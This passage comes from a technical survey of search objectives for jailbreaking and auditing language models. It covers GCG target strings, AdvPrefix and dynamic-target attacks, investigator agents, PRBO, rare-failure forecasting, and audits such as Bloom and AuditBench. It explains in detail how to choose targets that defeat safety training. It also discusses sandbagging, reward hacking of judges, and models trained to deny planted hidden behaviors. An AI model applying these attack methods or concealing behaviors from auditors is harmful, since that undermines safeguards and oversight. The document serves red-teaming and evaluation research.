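Feng and colleagues also tested directly whether a prefix can add knowledge. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B until it had memorized the WMDP-Bio answers, optimized a prefix on that copy using seven questions, and gave the prefix to the unmodified model. The unmodified model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge, but it may also have helped the model use what it already knew. To distinguish these explanations, they would need to optimize another prefix on the unmodified model and compare the gains.

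Two other results from Łucki and colleagues are harder to explain as the prompt supplying the answers. Removing a direction from the RMU model's activations brought its accuracy back to the original level without optimizing any text. Fine-tuning the model on ten general biology samples, with none of the hazardous material, brought accuracy to 61.6%.

### Testing with independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test from facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. They used correct answers as target text, but never the answers to the test questions, and they did not optimize a prompt.

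They compared each unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining:

Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

Using the retrained original model as the denominator controls for any general benefit of practice with the question format. For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was above 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, so most of the information was still in the weights. But the rate does not subtract lucky guesses, so even complete unlearning would not bring it to zero. If the original model scored 100%, guessing on four options would give a recovery rate of 25%.

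Deeb and Roger also ran the control that the GCG results lack. They invented names and birth years, took a model that had never seen them, retrained it on some, and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the retraining itself supplied little or no information about the test facts.

They then taught a model the birth years and applied unlearning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, much lower than for knowledge from the original training. Facts learned in a short extra round of training may be easier to remove, so tests that use such facts could make unlearning look more effective than it is.

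A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone either. A method might hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some facts would not expose the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on one problem helps with the next.

### When the target is a letter

Accuracy with the GCG prefix is lower when the model has to write out its answers. Łucki and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability. Feng and colleagues also found an accuracy of 53.9% with that method, but 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote. Łucki and colleagues had noticed that some prefixes restored fluent conversation, but that the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

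A model may therefore contain enough information to pick the right option without being able to give useful help. The answer letter is a sensitive measure of whether any hazardous knowledge remains, but a weaker measure of what a user could get from the model.

Answer letters are also awkward targets in tests for sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses no target string or search, and instead borrows a method that psychologists use to detect faked memory problems. A model guessing at random on 100 four-option questions will get 15 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. A model that repeatedly scores this low must have some access to the right answers to avoid them.

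When the prompt told them to underperform, the small models in that study favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed up on this behavior in Llama-3-8B. A model that always chooses "C" on four-option questions scores about 25% if the correct letters are evenly spread, the same as random guessing.

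A search toward the letter "C" can likewise succeed by making the model favor the third position, whatever answer is there. A quick check is to shuffle the options and run the same optimized input again. If the model still picks the third position, which now holds a different answer, the search changed its preference for a position and did not bring out knowledge.

### How short a prompt can reproduce a text?

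Schwarzschild and colleagues deal with the objection by limiting the length of the input. They want to know whether a model has memorized a particular text, such as a copyrighted passage. A prompt that contains the whole passage and an instruction to repeat it would prove nothing, so they look for the shortest prompt that makes the model write the text exactly. The adversarial compression ratio of a text y is

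ACR(y) = number of tokens in y / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces y

A text counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1. The search starts with a prompt of five random tokens and runs GCG with the text as its target string. If GCG succeeds, the next attempt uses one token fewer, and if it fails, the next uses five more.

By this measure, the open model Pythia-1.4B had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations. As controls, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried 100 random strings and sentences from news articles published after the model's training. GCG could force the model to produce such texts, but never with a prompt shorter than the text.

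The result for random strings follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Each prompt has only one greedy completion, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1. The news articles are a better control because ordinary English is predictable enough that a shorter prompt could in principle produce it.

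Short prompts also revealed text that simpler tests missed. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on profiles of invented authors, then applied unlearning to some of them. After 16 steps, the model could not complete any of the unlearned answers exactly, but a considerable share still had a ratio above 1. An instruction not to give famous quotations stopped a Llama-2 chat model from giving them but hardly changed the number of optimized tokens needed to produce one.

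GCG may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low but not too high. A model can also store a fact without having memorized any particular sentence about it. Feng and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio after unlearning as strong evidence that the information remains, and a low ratio as inconclusive.

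## What changes when a behavior search is given a description instead of a string?

Some behaviors have no typical wording. A model can flatter a user, insult someone or invent a fact in countless ways, and a search for any one string would miss nearly all of them. An auditor can describe the behavior instead, but the search then needs a way to score how well an output fits the description.

### Searching for the prompt and the output together

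Jones and colleagues (2023) treat auditing as an optimization problem. They search for a prompt x and an output o that the model generates from x under greedy decoding. The auditor supplies an auditing objective φ(x, o), which scores how well the pair shows the behavior. To find an exact string, the auditor sets φ to 1 if o is that string and 0 otherwise. To find toxic replies to innocent prompts, the auditor defines φ as the sum of a score for how harmless the prompt is and a score for how toxic the output is. A third objective rewards French prompts that lead to English outputs.

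Greedy decoding has no useful gradient, so the search maximizes

φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

where λ is a weight. The second term is the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed. The difference from GCG is that o can change during the search, so the search can settle on an output that the model is willing to write. Some fixed strings may be impossible to produce with any prompt.

The ARCA algorithm changes one token at a time in either the prompt or the output. An output token has to be likely given the tokens before it and make the tokens after it likely. A gradient captures only the second effect, and for the last output token it is zero. ARCA therefore computes the first effect exactly, which takes one pass of the model for the whole vocabulary, and uses gradients only for the rest.

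The choice of search algorithm matters most when the objective is a description. With fixed three-token toxic comments as targets, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-2 and AutoPrompt 29%, counting only comments that at least one run produced. When the objective was any toxic output from a non-toxic prompt, ARCA found examples reliably and AutoPrompt never found one.

The hard part was scoring toxicity, because the search found outputs that fooled neural toxicity classifiers. Jones and colleagues left those classifiers out of the objective and instead scored each token separately and added up the scores. A prompt and output were a valid pair if every prompt token had a toxicity probability below 0.01 and at least one output token had a probability above 0.5. Odd combinations of words can't fool this score, but it ignores context. It would count a sentence that mentions a slur to condemn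 it and miss an insult made of ordinary words, so in practice the search looked for outputs containing offensive words.

### Training a model to write the prompts

ARCA starts from scratch for every new behavior. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had already used one language model to write test questions for another, and a classifier to pick out the bad replies. The investigator agents of Li and colleagues are more specific, since each is a language model trained to take a target as input and write a prompt that elicits it.

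In string elicitation, the target is an exact text y, and the investigator's reward for a prompt x is log p(y | x), the log-probability that the tested model assigns to y. In rubric elicitation, the target is a question about the response and the desired answer, such as "Does the response support this claim?" and "Yes". The tested model writes a response to x, and the reward is the log-probability that a verifier model assigns to the desired answer after reading that response.

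Both versions add two terms to the average reward:

objective = reward + β₁ · (average of −log q(x | y)) − β₂ · (average of −log p(x))

Here q(x | y) is the probability that the investigator writes x when asked for y, and p(x) is the probability that the tested model gives to the prompt as a piece of text. The β₁ term is the investigator's entropy, which is high when it spreads its attempts over many different prompts. The β₂ term penalizes gibberish, which the tested model finds improbable. (For a rubric, the rubric takes the place of y.)

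If β₁ and β₂ both equal 1, the ideal investigator for a string draws prompts in proportion to p(x) · p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, it favors the prompts most likely to have come before y if the model had written both. GCG searches for the prompt that makes y most likely, however strange that prompt is. Li and colleagues used smaller weights in practice (0.6 and 0.1 in one experiment), which shifts the investigator partway back toward prompts that make y most likely.

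Training has three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The researchers collect ordinary prompts, record the tested model's responses, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. This gets it onto the right topic but rarely produces the exact string.
2. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. The investigator writes several prompts for the same string, and the training favors those that make the string more likely.
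3. Frank–Wolfe iterations, named after a 1956 optimization method. The researchers repeat the second stage several times, each time penalizing prompts that the earlier investigators would have written. The final investigator combines all the rounds.

The third stage is meant to prevent a problem with DPO alone, which often converged on a single trick. The investigator learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the target string, which works because language models readily copy text. Such a prompt earns a high reward but contains the output it is meant to elicit, a problem that also affects capability elicitation. Jones and colleagues had prevented this by forbidding the prompt and output from sharing any tokens.

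Li and colleagues measured the effect on 4,096 passages that Llama-3.1 8B had written itself. The scores are based on log-probability, so values closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average score | Score of the best prompt from several tries | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| With DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| All Frank–Wolfe rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

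DPO produced the strongest prompts on average but cut entropy by more than half. The combined investigator's prompts were weaker on average, but their variety led to the best single prompt. In its second round, the investigator put background facts into a table before the passage, and in its third, it wrote text that the passage would naturally continue.

On 574 harmful strings from AdvBench, the DPO investigator made Llama-3.1 8B write the exact string in 98.8% of cases, using the best of 25 prompts for each. The supervised investigator succeeded in 2.6% of cases, and the combined one in 97.7%. Entropy rose from 0.107 with DPO to 3.416 with all the rounds, but the new prompts were less varied than this suggests. Li and colleagues print one example from each of the four rounds, and every prompt contains the target string and tells the model to say it. The 98.8% is therefore mainly evidence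 that this model will repeat a threatening sentence when told to, and little evidence about whether it would ever threaten anyone on its own.

### From a description back to a string

The rubric experiments are closer to what an auditor wants. Li and colleagues made 3,600 rubrics from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and 3,804 from descriptions of disordered behavior in a psychiatric manual. With 25 prompts per rubric, the combined investigator elicited a matching response for 85% of the hallucination rubrics and 81% of the aberrant-behavior rubrics. The supervised investigator had already reached 82% and 76%, so the later training added only a few percentage points.

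Li and colleagues first tried the obvious method, which was to train the investigator directly on the verifier's score. It did much worse than a method with two stages:

1. One model reads the rubric and writes a response that the verifier accepts.
2. A second model writes a prompt that makes the tested model produce that response, exactly as in string elicitation.

They compared the two methods on rubrics made from ordinary chat data. The right-hand column converts each average log-probability back into a probability.

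| Source of the prompt | Verifier's average log-probability | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −1.13 | 32% |
| DPO directly on the rubric | −1.13 | 32% |
| DPO in two stages | −0.70 | 50% |
| The prompts behind the original responses | −0.77 | 46% |

Training directly on the rubric achieved nothing measurable, while the two-stage method did slightly better than the prompts the researchers had used to make the rubrics. A likely reason direct training failed is that a judge's verdict often stays the same when a prompt gets closer to working, whereas the probability of a fixed string changes. Confirm Labs used fixed strings for this reason.

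The immediate target is still a string, but a model drafts it to fit the rubric, so nobody has to choose it by hand. The fluency term favors drafts that the tested model is likely to produce. This should reduce the problem with openings like "Sure, here is", which some models hardly ever use. The second stage still gives no credit to a prompt that brings out a different suitable response, but the final test does because it applies the rubric.

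The ablation covers one dataset and one 8-billion-parameter model, and it doesn't show that a judge's score is useless as a search objective. Geisler and colleagues' gradient-based attack on circuit breakers worked much better with a judge's score than with a fixed string.

### Gaps in the description

A search guided by a description can succeed by finding outputs that fit the description's wording but not its intention. One hallucination rubric was the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten and starting to change, and the model accepted the premise and added details about the vampire's saliva. Li and colleagues present this as an elicited hallucination, but most readers would call it fiction. The verifier and the model under test were both Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct, so they may have shared some misconceptions. Li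 and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results involved reward hacking, in which training exploits a flaw in the judge.

Judges can also mistake harmless responses for toxic ones. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), a trained model asked Llama-2 how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. Llama-2 answered politely that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gave that answer a 98.7% probability of being toxic.

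A judge's errors matter more when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model shows a behavior in 100 of a million responses, and a judge catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,100 responses, and only about 1% of those will be real cases. A search makes this worse because it keeps whatever the judge scores highly, including the judge's mistakes.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogs more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six recent open models. Its judge follows a rubric of yes-or-no questions, and an early version of the judge for self-harm advice counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation. To fix such errors, the researchers ran the search against a draft rubric. A person then labeled what the search found, and a language model rewrote the rubric wherever the judge and the person disagreed. They repeated this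 until the two agreed consistently.

This procedure corrects false alarms better than omissions. The person sees only what the search found, so they may never review a form of the behavior that the draft rubric excludes. However, the catalog contains behaviors that few people would have thought to write a target string for. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat.

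### From finding a behavior to estimating how often it happens

A successful prompt shows that a behavior is possible, but not how common it is. For each pattern in WeirdChat, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many new responses and counted how many showed it. Some behaviors appeared in about 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them. Rarer behaviors require more samples to count, and small samples give a search almost no information about which prompt works better. If a behavior appears once in a thousand responses to one prompt and once in a hundred to another, a sample of 50 will contain no examples 95% of the time for the first prompt and 61% for the second.

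The propensity bound (PRBO), from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, is a way around this. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy criteria written in ordinary language. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* how it helps train an investigator. When nearly every early prompt is refused and scores zero, the scores don't show which prompts came closest to working. PRBO takes its responses from a modified version of the model that shows the behavior more readily, then corrects for how likely the original model was to write them.

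The correction uses a standard identity called importance sampling. Let S(y) be the judge's score for a response y, let p be the original model and let m be the modified one. Then

average of S(y) over responses from p = average of S(y) · p(y | x) / m(y | x) over responses from m

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so, for scores above zero,

log(average score under p) ≥ average over m of [log S(y) + log p(y | x) − log m(y | x)]

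The right-hand side is the lower bound. Suppose that every response from the modified model shows the behavior fully, and that the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each response than the modified model is. The bound is then one in a thousand. If a better prompt narrows the gap to a factor of 100, the bound rises to one in a hundred, even though an ordinary test of either prompt would probably not have found the behavior.

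The term log p(y | x) is the token-forcing loss with its sign reversed. PRBO averages it over many strings that the modified model wrote and the judge scored, instead of using one string that a person chose. This removes much, but not all, of the dependence on wording. If the modified model expresses the behavior in ways that the original never would, the bound will be very low even when the behavior is common in the original. A high value is therefore evidence that the behavior is common, provided the judge is right, but a low value is inconclusive.

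The evidence on how well PRBO guides a search is mixed. Burzyński and colleagues trained investigators on eight harmful behaviors together and tested them on 39 others. Investigators trained with PRBO succeeded in an average of 60% of attempts on one open model and 63% on another, compared with 7% and 56% for those trained directly on the judge's score. But when they trained a separate investigator for each of several difficult behaviors, PRBO almost always failed, often because the investigator kept refusing to write the prompts.

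### Forecasting rare failures

PRBO concerns one prompt at a time. A developer may also want to know what will happen across all the prompts users send. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* points out that a jailbreaking technique can fail thousands of times in testing and still work at least once in a million attempts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the share of sampled responses that show the behavior. From a small test set they forecast three quantities for a much larger number of queries n:

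- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response if the model answers each query once.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is about 63%.

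The forecast extrapolates a trend in the highest elicitation probabilities. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, then −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would have shown no failures, while a deployment 100 times larger would probably include a query that fails one time in ten. The trend is fitted to only the ten highest values in the test set, so a few unusual queries can distort the forecast.

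Most of their experiments measured the probability of one fixed output containing dangerous information, since this takes a single pass of the model. They note that this measure misses correct instructions worded any other way, even if only the word order changes. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast worst-query risk for as many as 90,000 queries. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from average queries was too low 72% of the time.

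A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and counted those that contained a keyword specific to each substance. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.17 in the predicted probability. The extreme values again followed the expected trend in many cases, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on a fixed string. But the keyword is a crude substitute for a description, because a warning that mentions the word would also count.

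Jones, Tong and colleagues compare forecasting with searches such as GCG. A search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss common ones by optimizing the wrong part of the input or getting stuck. Forecasting avoids both problems, but it assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, which would be false if an attacker adapted to the model.

### Audits that begin with a written description

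Language models can now carry out most of an audit. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool published by Anthropic, starts from a researcher's written description of a behavior, with optional example transcripts. For example, one description defines self-preferential bias as a model's tendency to knowingly choose options that favor itself when it should be a neutral judge. An agent studies the description, invents scenarios, and plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the tested model. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

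To validate the scores, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed models to behave in one of ten odd ways. Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, though the team had refined the instructions partly by studying that judge's mistakes.

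The same description can still give different results depending on which model interprets it. When Gupta and colleagues asked for questions to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model did. In another test, they instructed a model to become steadily more peppy during a conversation. It scored about 6 points higher than an ordinary model when most models played the user, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. Adding one example transcript raised the measured rates of self-preferential bias, and longer conversations tended to lower them because the tested model had a chance to correct itself. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the full configuration with every Bloom score.

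Any two researchers will agree on whether a model wrote a target string, but an elicitation rate for a described behavior, such as 30%, applies only to the scenarios and judge used to measure it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least self-preferential bias in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other models changed considerably with how much reasoning the auditing model did.

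In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe both the behavior and the input in words. They begin with 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", and search for categories of ordinary questions that often lead a model to break one. A category might be questions in Chinese about family roles. One model writes sample questions for the category, the tested model answers them, and a reward model scores how badly each answer violates the principle. The category's score combines these scores.

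One search method uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other keeps a pool of the worst-scoring questions so far, asks a language model what they have in common, and tests new questions from the resulting category and its variants. On seven models, both methods found categories that drew worse behavior than those found by random sampling with the same number of questions. In one case, questions in Chinese that asked for a numbered list of future technologies were much more likely to produce predictions that AI would rule humanity. Because the result is a category, the developer learns what kind of user would run into the problem, which a GCG suffix doesn't reveal.

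This method can also miss failures. A filter lowers the score of questions that explicitly ask for bad behavior, so it partly determines what counts as a surprising failure. The researchers also trained the models that write categories and questions on public chat logs such as WildChat, so the search is less likely to cover kinds of use that are rare in those logs, such as long tasks with software tools.

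### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

Someone must still suspect a behavior before they can describe it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test what happens without that suspicion. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and then trained the models to deny having it. Before the denial training, models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for models that had learned it from example conversations. After the stronger of two kinds of denial training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

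An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model, told only that the model had a planted behavior. The agent made up to ten guesses, and a classifier checked whether any matched the behavior. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used another model to write many varied inputs, such as the beginnings of documents for the tested model to complete, and showed the agent all the results. The benefit was mostly limited to models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

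Written instructions can narrow even an open-ended audit. One tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, another of Anthropic's auditing programs. Petri turns short seed instructions into test conversations, and most of its 106 default seeds concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. With the transcripts, the agent's success rate fell to 30.9%. It got better at spotting models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at spotting a strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual. In half of those runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

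The agents sometimes misread the evidence they found. Petri's summaries of one model plainly described enthusiasm that grew as the conversation went on, which was the planted behavior, but the agents took it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not remove the odd behaviors that Llama already had, so the classifier marks an agent wrong for reporting one of these, even though the behavior is real.

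## Can better-chosen strings repair the objective?

The smallest fix is to keep the token-forcing loss but choose a better target string. The rest of the attack stays the same, so a tester can use this fix with GCG or any other search that optimizes for fixed text. Zhu and colleagues, who labeled the 800 attacks by hand, built AdvPrefix to choose the string automatically.

### How AdvPrefix chooses an opening

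Before the search begins, AdvPrefix estimates how likely the model is to write a given opening and how likely it is to comply after writing it, for each request and each tested model.

1. Candidates. Models that someone has altered so that they rarely refuse answer the request several times, and the software cuts openings of various lengths from their answers. It discards duplicates and anything that begins with a refusal.
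2. Compliance. The software prefills the tested model's answer with each candidate and samples 25 continuations. A judge determines the share of continuations that comply, a(t).
3. Likelihood. The software computes the token-forcing loss of each candidate t for the starting prompt x₀, before any optimization.
4. Choice. The candidate with the lowest score becomes the target string, where

score(t) = −log p(t | x₀) − 20 · log a(t)

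Longer openings tend to do better on compliance and worse on likelihood, so the weight of 20 on compliance matters a good deal. With a weight of 1, the score would be the negative log of the product of the two probabilities before the search. But the search will make the opening far more likely, while its loss doesn't measure compliance, so it makes sense to give compliance more weight. At a weight of 20, an opening with twice the compliance rate scores better even if the model is initially a million times less likely to write it (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million). Zhu and colleagues tuned the weight on a separate set of requests, and point out that likelihood can count for less when the search is stronger.

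### Several openings at once

AdvPrefix can also select several openings, t₁ to tₖ, and minimize

L(x) = −log [p(t₁ | x) + … + p(tₖ | x)]

The sum of the selected openings' probabilities is the probability that the answer begins with any one of them, provided that no opening is the beginning of another. Otherwise, the sum would count some answers twice. This invented example has two target openings and two candidate prompts.

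| | Prompt E | Prompt F |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sure, here is" | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "Here is" | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Loss on "Sure, here is" alone | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| Average of the two separate losses | 2.30 | 2.65 |
| Two-prefix loss | 1.39 | 0.67 |

Prompt F produces one of the two openings 51% of the time, compared with 25% for Prompt E. A search for "Sure, here is" alone would still keep Prompt E. A search that averaged the two losses would also keep Prompt E, because the average penalizes Prompt F for making one opening unlikely even though the attack needs only one. The two-prefix loss ranks Prompt F first.

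Each opening affects the gradient in proportion to its share of the sum, which is 98% for "Here is" under Prompt F. The search therefore concentrates on whichever opening the model is most likely to produce. This relaxes the overconstraint but does not address misspecification, because the sum counts an opening's probability the same way regardless of how often that opening leads to compliance. Only the earlier selection step excludes openings that seldom lead to compliance.

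With a 20-token suffix, using four openings instead of one raised the success rate on Llama-3.1 from 45% to 60%, but changed it by no more than two percentage points on the other three models.

### The string and the rest of the prompt

The abstract of the AdvPrefix paper reports that replacing GCG's default strings raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80% in attacks that optimize the whole prompt. The main text also reports a rise from 16% to 70% in attacks that add a 40-token suffix to the request. For both types of attack, the table compares the default string with a single selected opening.

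| Model | Suffix, default string | Suffix, selected string | Whole prompt, default string | Whole prompt, selected string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 26.1% | 38.6% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.4% | 69.7% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.5% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 9.5% | 51.0% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

On Llama-3, the selected string accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Optimizing the whole prompt did not help with the default string and added about ten points with the selected one. A tester using only "Sure, here is" would have missed most of the failures that GCG could find. On Llama-3.1, optimizing the whole prompt had already helped a great deal, and the selected string added only 12 more points.

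The selected strings also help AutoDAN, a search that writes more readable prompts than GCG. It went from 5.2% to 77.9% on Llama-3 with these strings, but gained 9 to 16 points on the other three models.

The kinds of failure also changed. With 20-token suffixes on Llama-3, direct refusals fell from 45.6% to 23.7% of attacks and incomplete answers from 22.1% to 4.1%, so both faults of the default string became less serious. Unfaithful answers fell by about half on Gemma-2, to 35%, but rose on Llama-3.1 from 18.1% to 33.0%. Llama-3.1 probably now gave the opening and then went off topic in response to some attacks it had previously refused outright.

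Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety training failed to generalize to new openings, and suggest adding their selected openings to the training data. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. AdvPrefix picks the openings that most often led to compliance, so these openings would lead to compliance more often than an arbitrary phrase even on a model whose developers had never trained it on "Sure, here is".

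The default string nevertheless remains in use. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), which improves the search for GCG suffixes, still scores each suffix by the loss on one affirmative prefix per request. The extra computation may be part of the reason, since AdvPrefix needs 25 sampled answers for every candidate and must repeat the selection for each new model.

### Targets that change during the search

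AdvPrefix chooses its strings before the search starts, when the model still refuses. As the prompt changes, other harmful answers may come within reach. Xiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Target Attack*, therefore replace the target during the search with answers from the tested model itself. (Later versions of the paper call the method Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack.)

In each round, the model generates 30 answers to the current prompt, using sampling settings that make unusual answers more common. GPTFuzzer, a small classifier trained to recognize harmful text, scores them, and the beginning of the highest-scoring answer becomes the temporary target. The search takes ten steps toward this target before the next round begins. The loss is still the token-forcing loss, with extra terms that favor a fluent suffix and discourage words associated with refusals.

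In one of the paper's examples, the fixed target had a log-probability of −52.63 before optimization and the sampled target −36.68, which makes the sampled target about eight million times as likely. Part of such a gap can come from length. After a few steps, the sampled target's log-probability rose to −28.03. The chance of that exact string was still below one in a trillion, so the attack does not depend on the model writing it. Optimizing for the target only has to make similar answers more likely.

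The first target may not be harmful. If all 30 answers are refusals, the search aims at whichever one the classifier rates most harmful until the next round of sampling, which may produce a better target. In an experiment on Llama-3 with a total of 200 optimization steps, more frequent sampling raised the success rate from 34% with a single round to 85% with ten rounds and 100% with 200 rounds of one step each. The 34% is well below the 75% that AdvPrefix reached on the same model and benchmark, so a string isn't a good target merely because the model wrote it.

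More rounds also mean more sampled answers, from 30 in the single-round version to as many as 6,000 in the longest. The experiment held the number of optimization steps constant but not the amount of sampling, so some of the gain may come from having more answers to choose from. Even so, the method took only 3.7 hours to attack 100 requests, compared with 23.7 for AdvPrefix and 53.6 for GCG.

### When the judge that picks the target also scores the attack

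Xiu and colleagues compared their method with fixed targets on 100 requests from each of two benchmarks, using three judges. The success rates are averages over five open models, calculated from their results.

| Judge | GCG, AdvBench | AdvPrefix, AdvBench | Dynamic targets, AdvBench | GCG, HarmBench | AdvPrefix, HarmBench | Dynamic targets, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 24.8% | 78.4% | 90.8% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 64.8% |
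| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 89.4% | 89.2% | 34.4% | 63.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.8% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 42.0% | 77.8% | 86.0% |

Dynamic targets and AdvPrefix both beat GCG's default string by a wide margin under all three judges. Whether dynamic targets beat AdvPrefix is less clear. On AdvBench, they led by 12 points when scored by GPTFuzzer, which was also used to select the targets, but the two methods were level under the other two judges. On Qwen2.5, GPTFuzzer rated 81% of the dynamic attacks as successful and GPT-4 only 59%, while AdvPrefix scored 79% and 90% respectively. The search seems to have sometimes found answers that GPTFuzzer misclassified as harmful. On HarmBench, however, dynamic targets were ahead under all three judges, so selecting targets with GPTFuzzer can't fully explain their advantage there.

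The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of target either, because the dynamic attack, unlike GCG, treats the suffix tokens as continuous values while optimizing them.

A later version of the paper reports a much larger gap. It allows each method 300 optimization steps, and GPT-4o scores the answers on harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and willingness to answer. On AdvBench, the dynamic attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests to four models, while AdvPrefix averaged 29%. On Llama-3, AdvPrefix did worse than GCG with its default string (25% against 42%), whereas Zhu and colleagues had found the reverse using 1,000 steps. A short search may hurt AdvPrefix in particular, because it favors openings that lead to compliance even if the model is initially very unlikely to produce them.

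Xiu and colleagues argue that using the same judge for every method keeps the comparison fair. But only their attack also uses that judge to choose its targets, which gives it an advantage wherever the judge is wrong. They also count a request as a success if any answer tested during the search passes. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of failed answers, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success in 30 tests of failed answers would be 26%. The same version reports a 100% success rate on 40 models without the 300-step limit, and one request took 926 rounds. Over that many rounds, a judge with a 1% error rate would almost certainly have made a mistake. The team checked some verdicts by hand and agreed with them, but gives no error rate.

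AdvPrefix has the same weakness in a milder form. Zhu and colleagues used their own judge both to select openings and to score the final attacks. It agreed with human labels on 91.8% of responses overall but only 86.0% on Gemma-2, where unfaithful answers are common. If the judge labels an off-topic answer as compliant, AdvPrefix can select the opening that leads to it. Sampling error also affects the selection. For an opening that leads to compliance half the time, an estimate from 25 answers has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the highest-scoring of many candidates will usually have an estimate that is too high.

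The team checked the results with three other judges. For whole-prompt attacks on Llama-3, the selected strings raised the success rate by 44 to 70 points, depending on the judge, so the gain was large under every judge tested. On Llama-3.1, the estimated gain ranged from 6 to 21 points.

### Answers that nobody generated

Even a perfect judge can choose only among the candidate strings it receives. AdvPrefix takes these from altered models, whose typical responses may differ from those of the model under test. If every candidate begins with a title or an offer of a guide, the search does not reward a prompt that makes the tested model comply by writing a story or a block of code.

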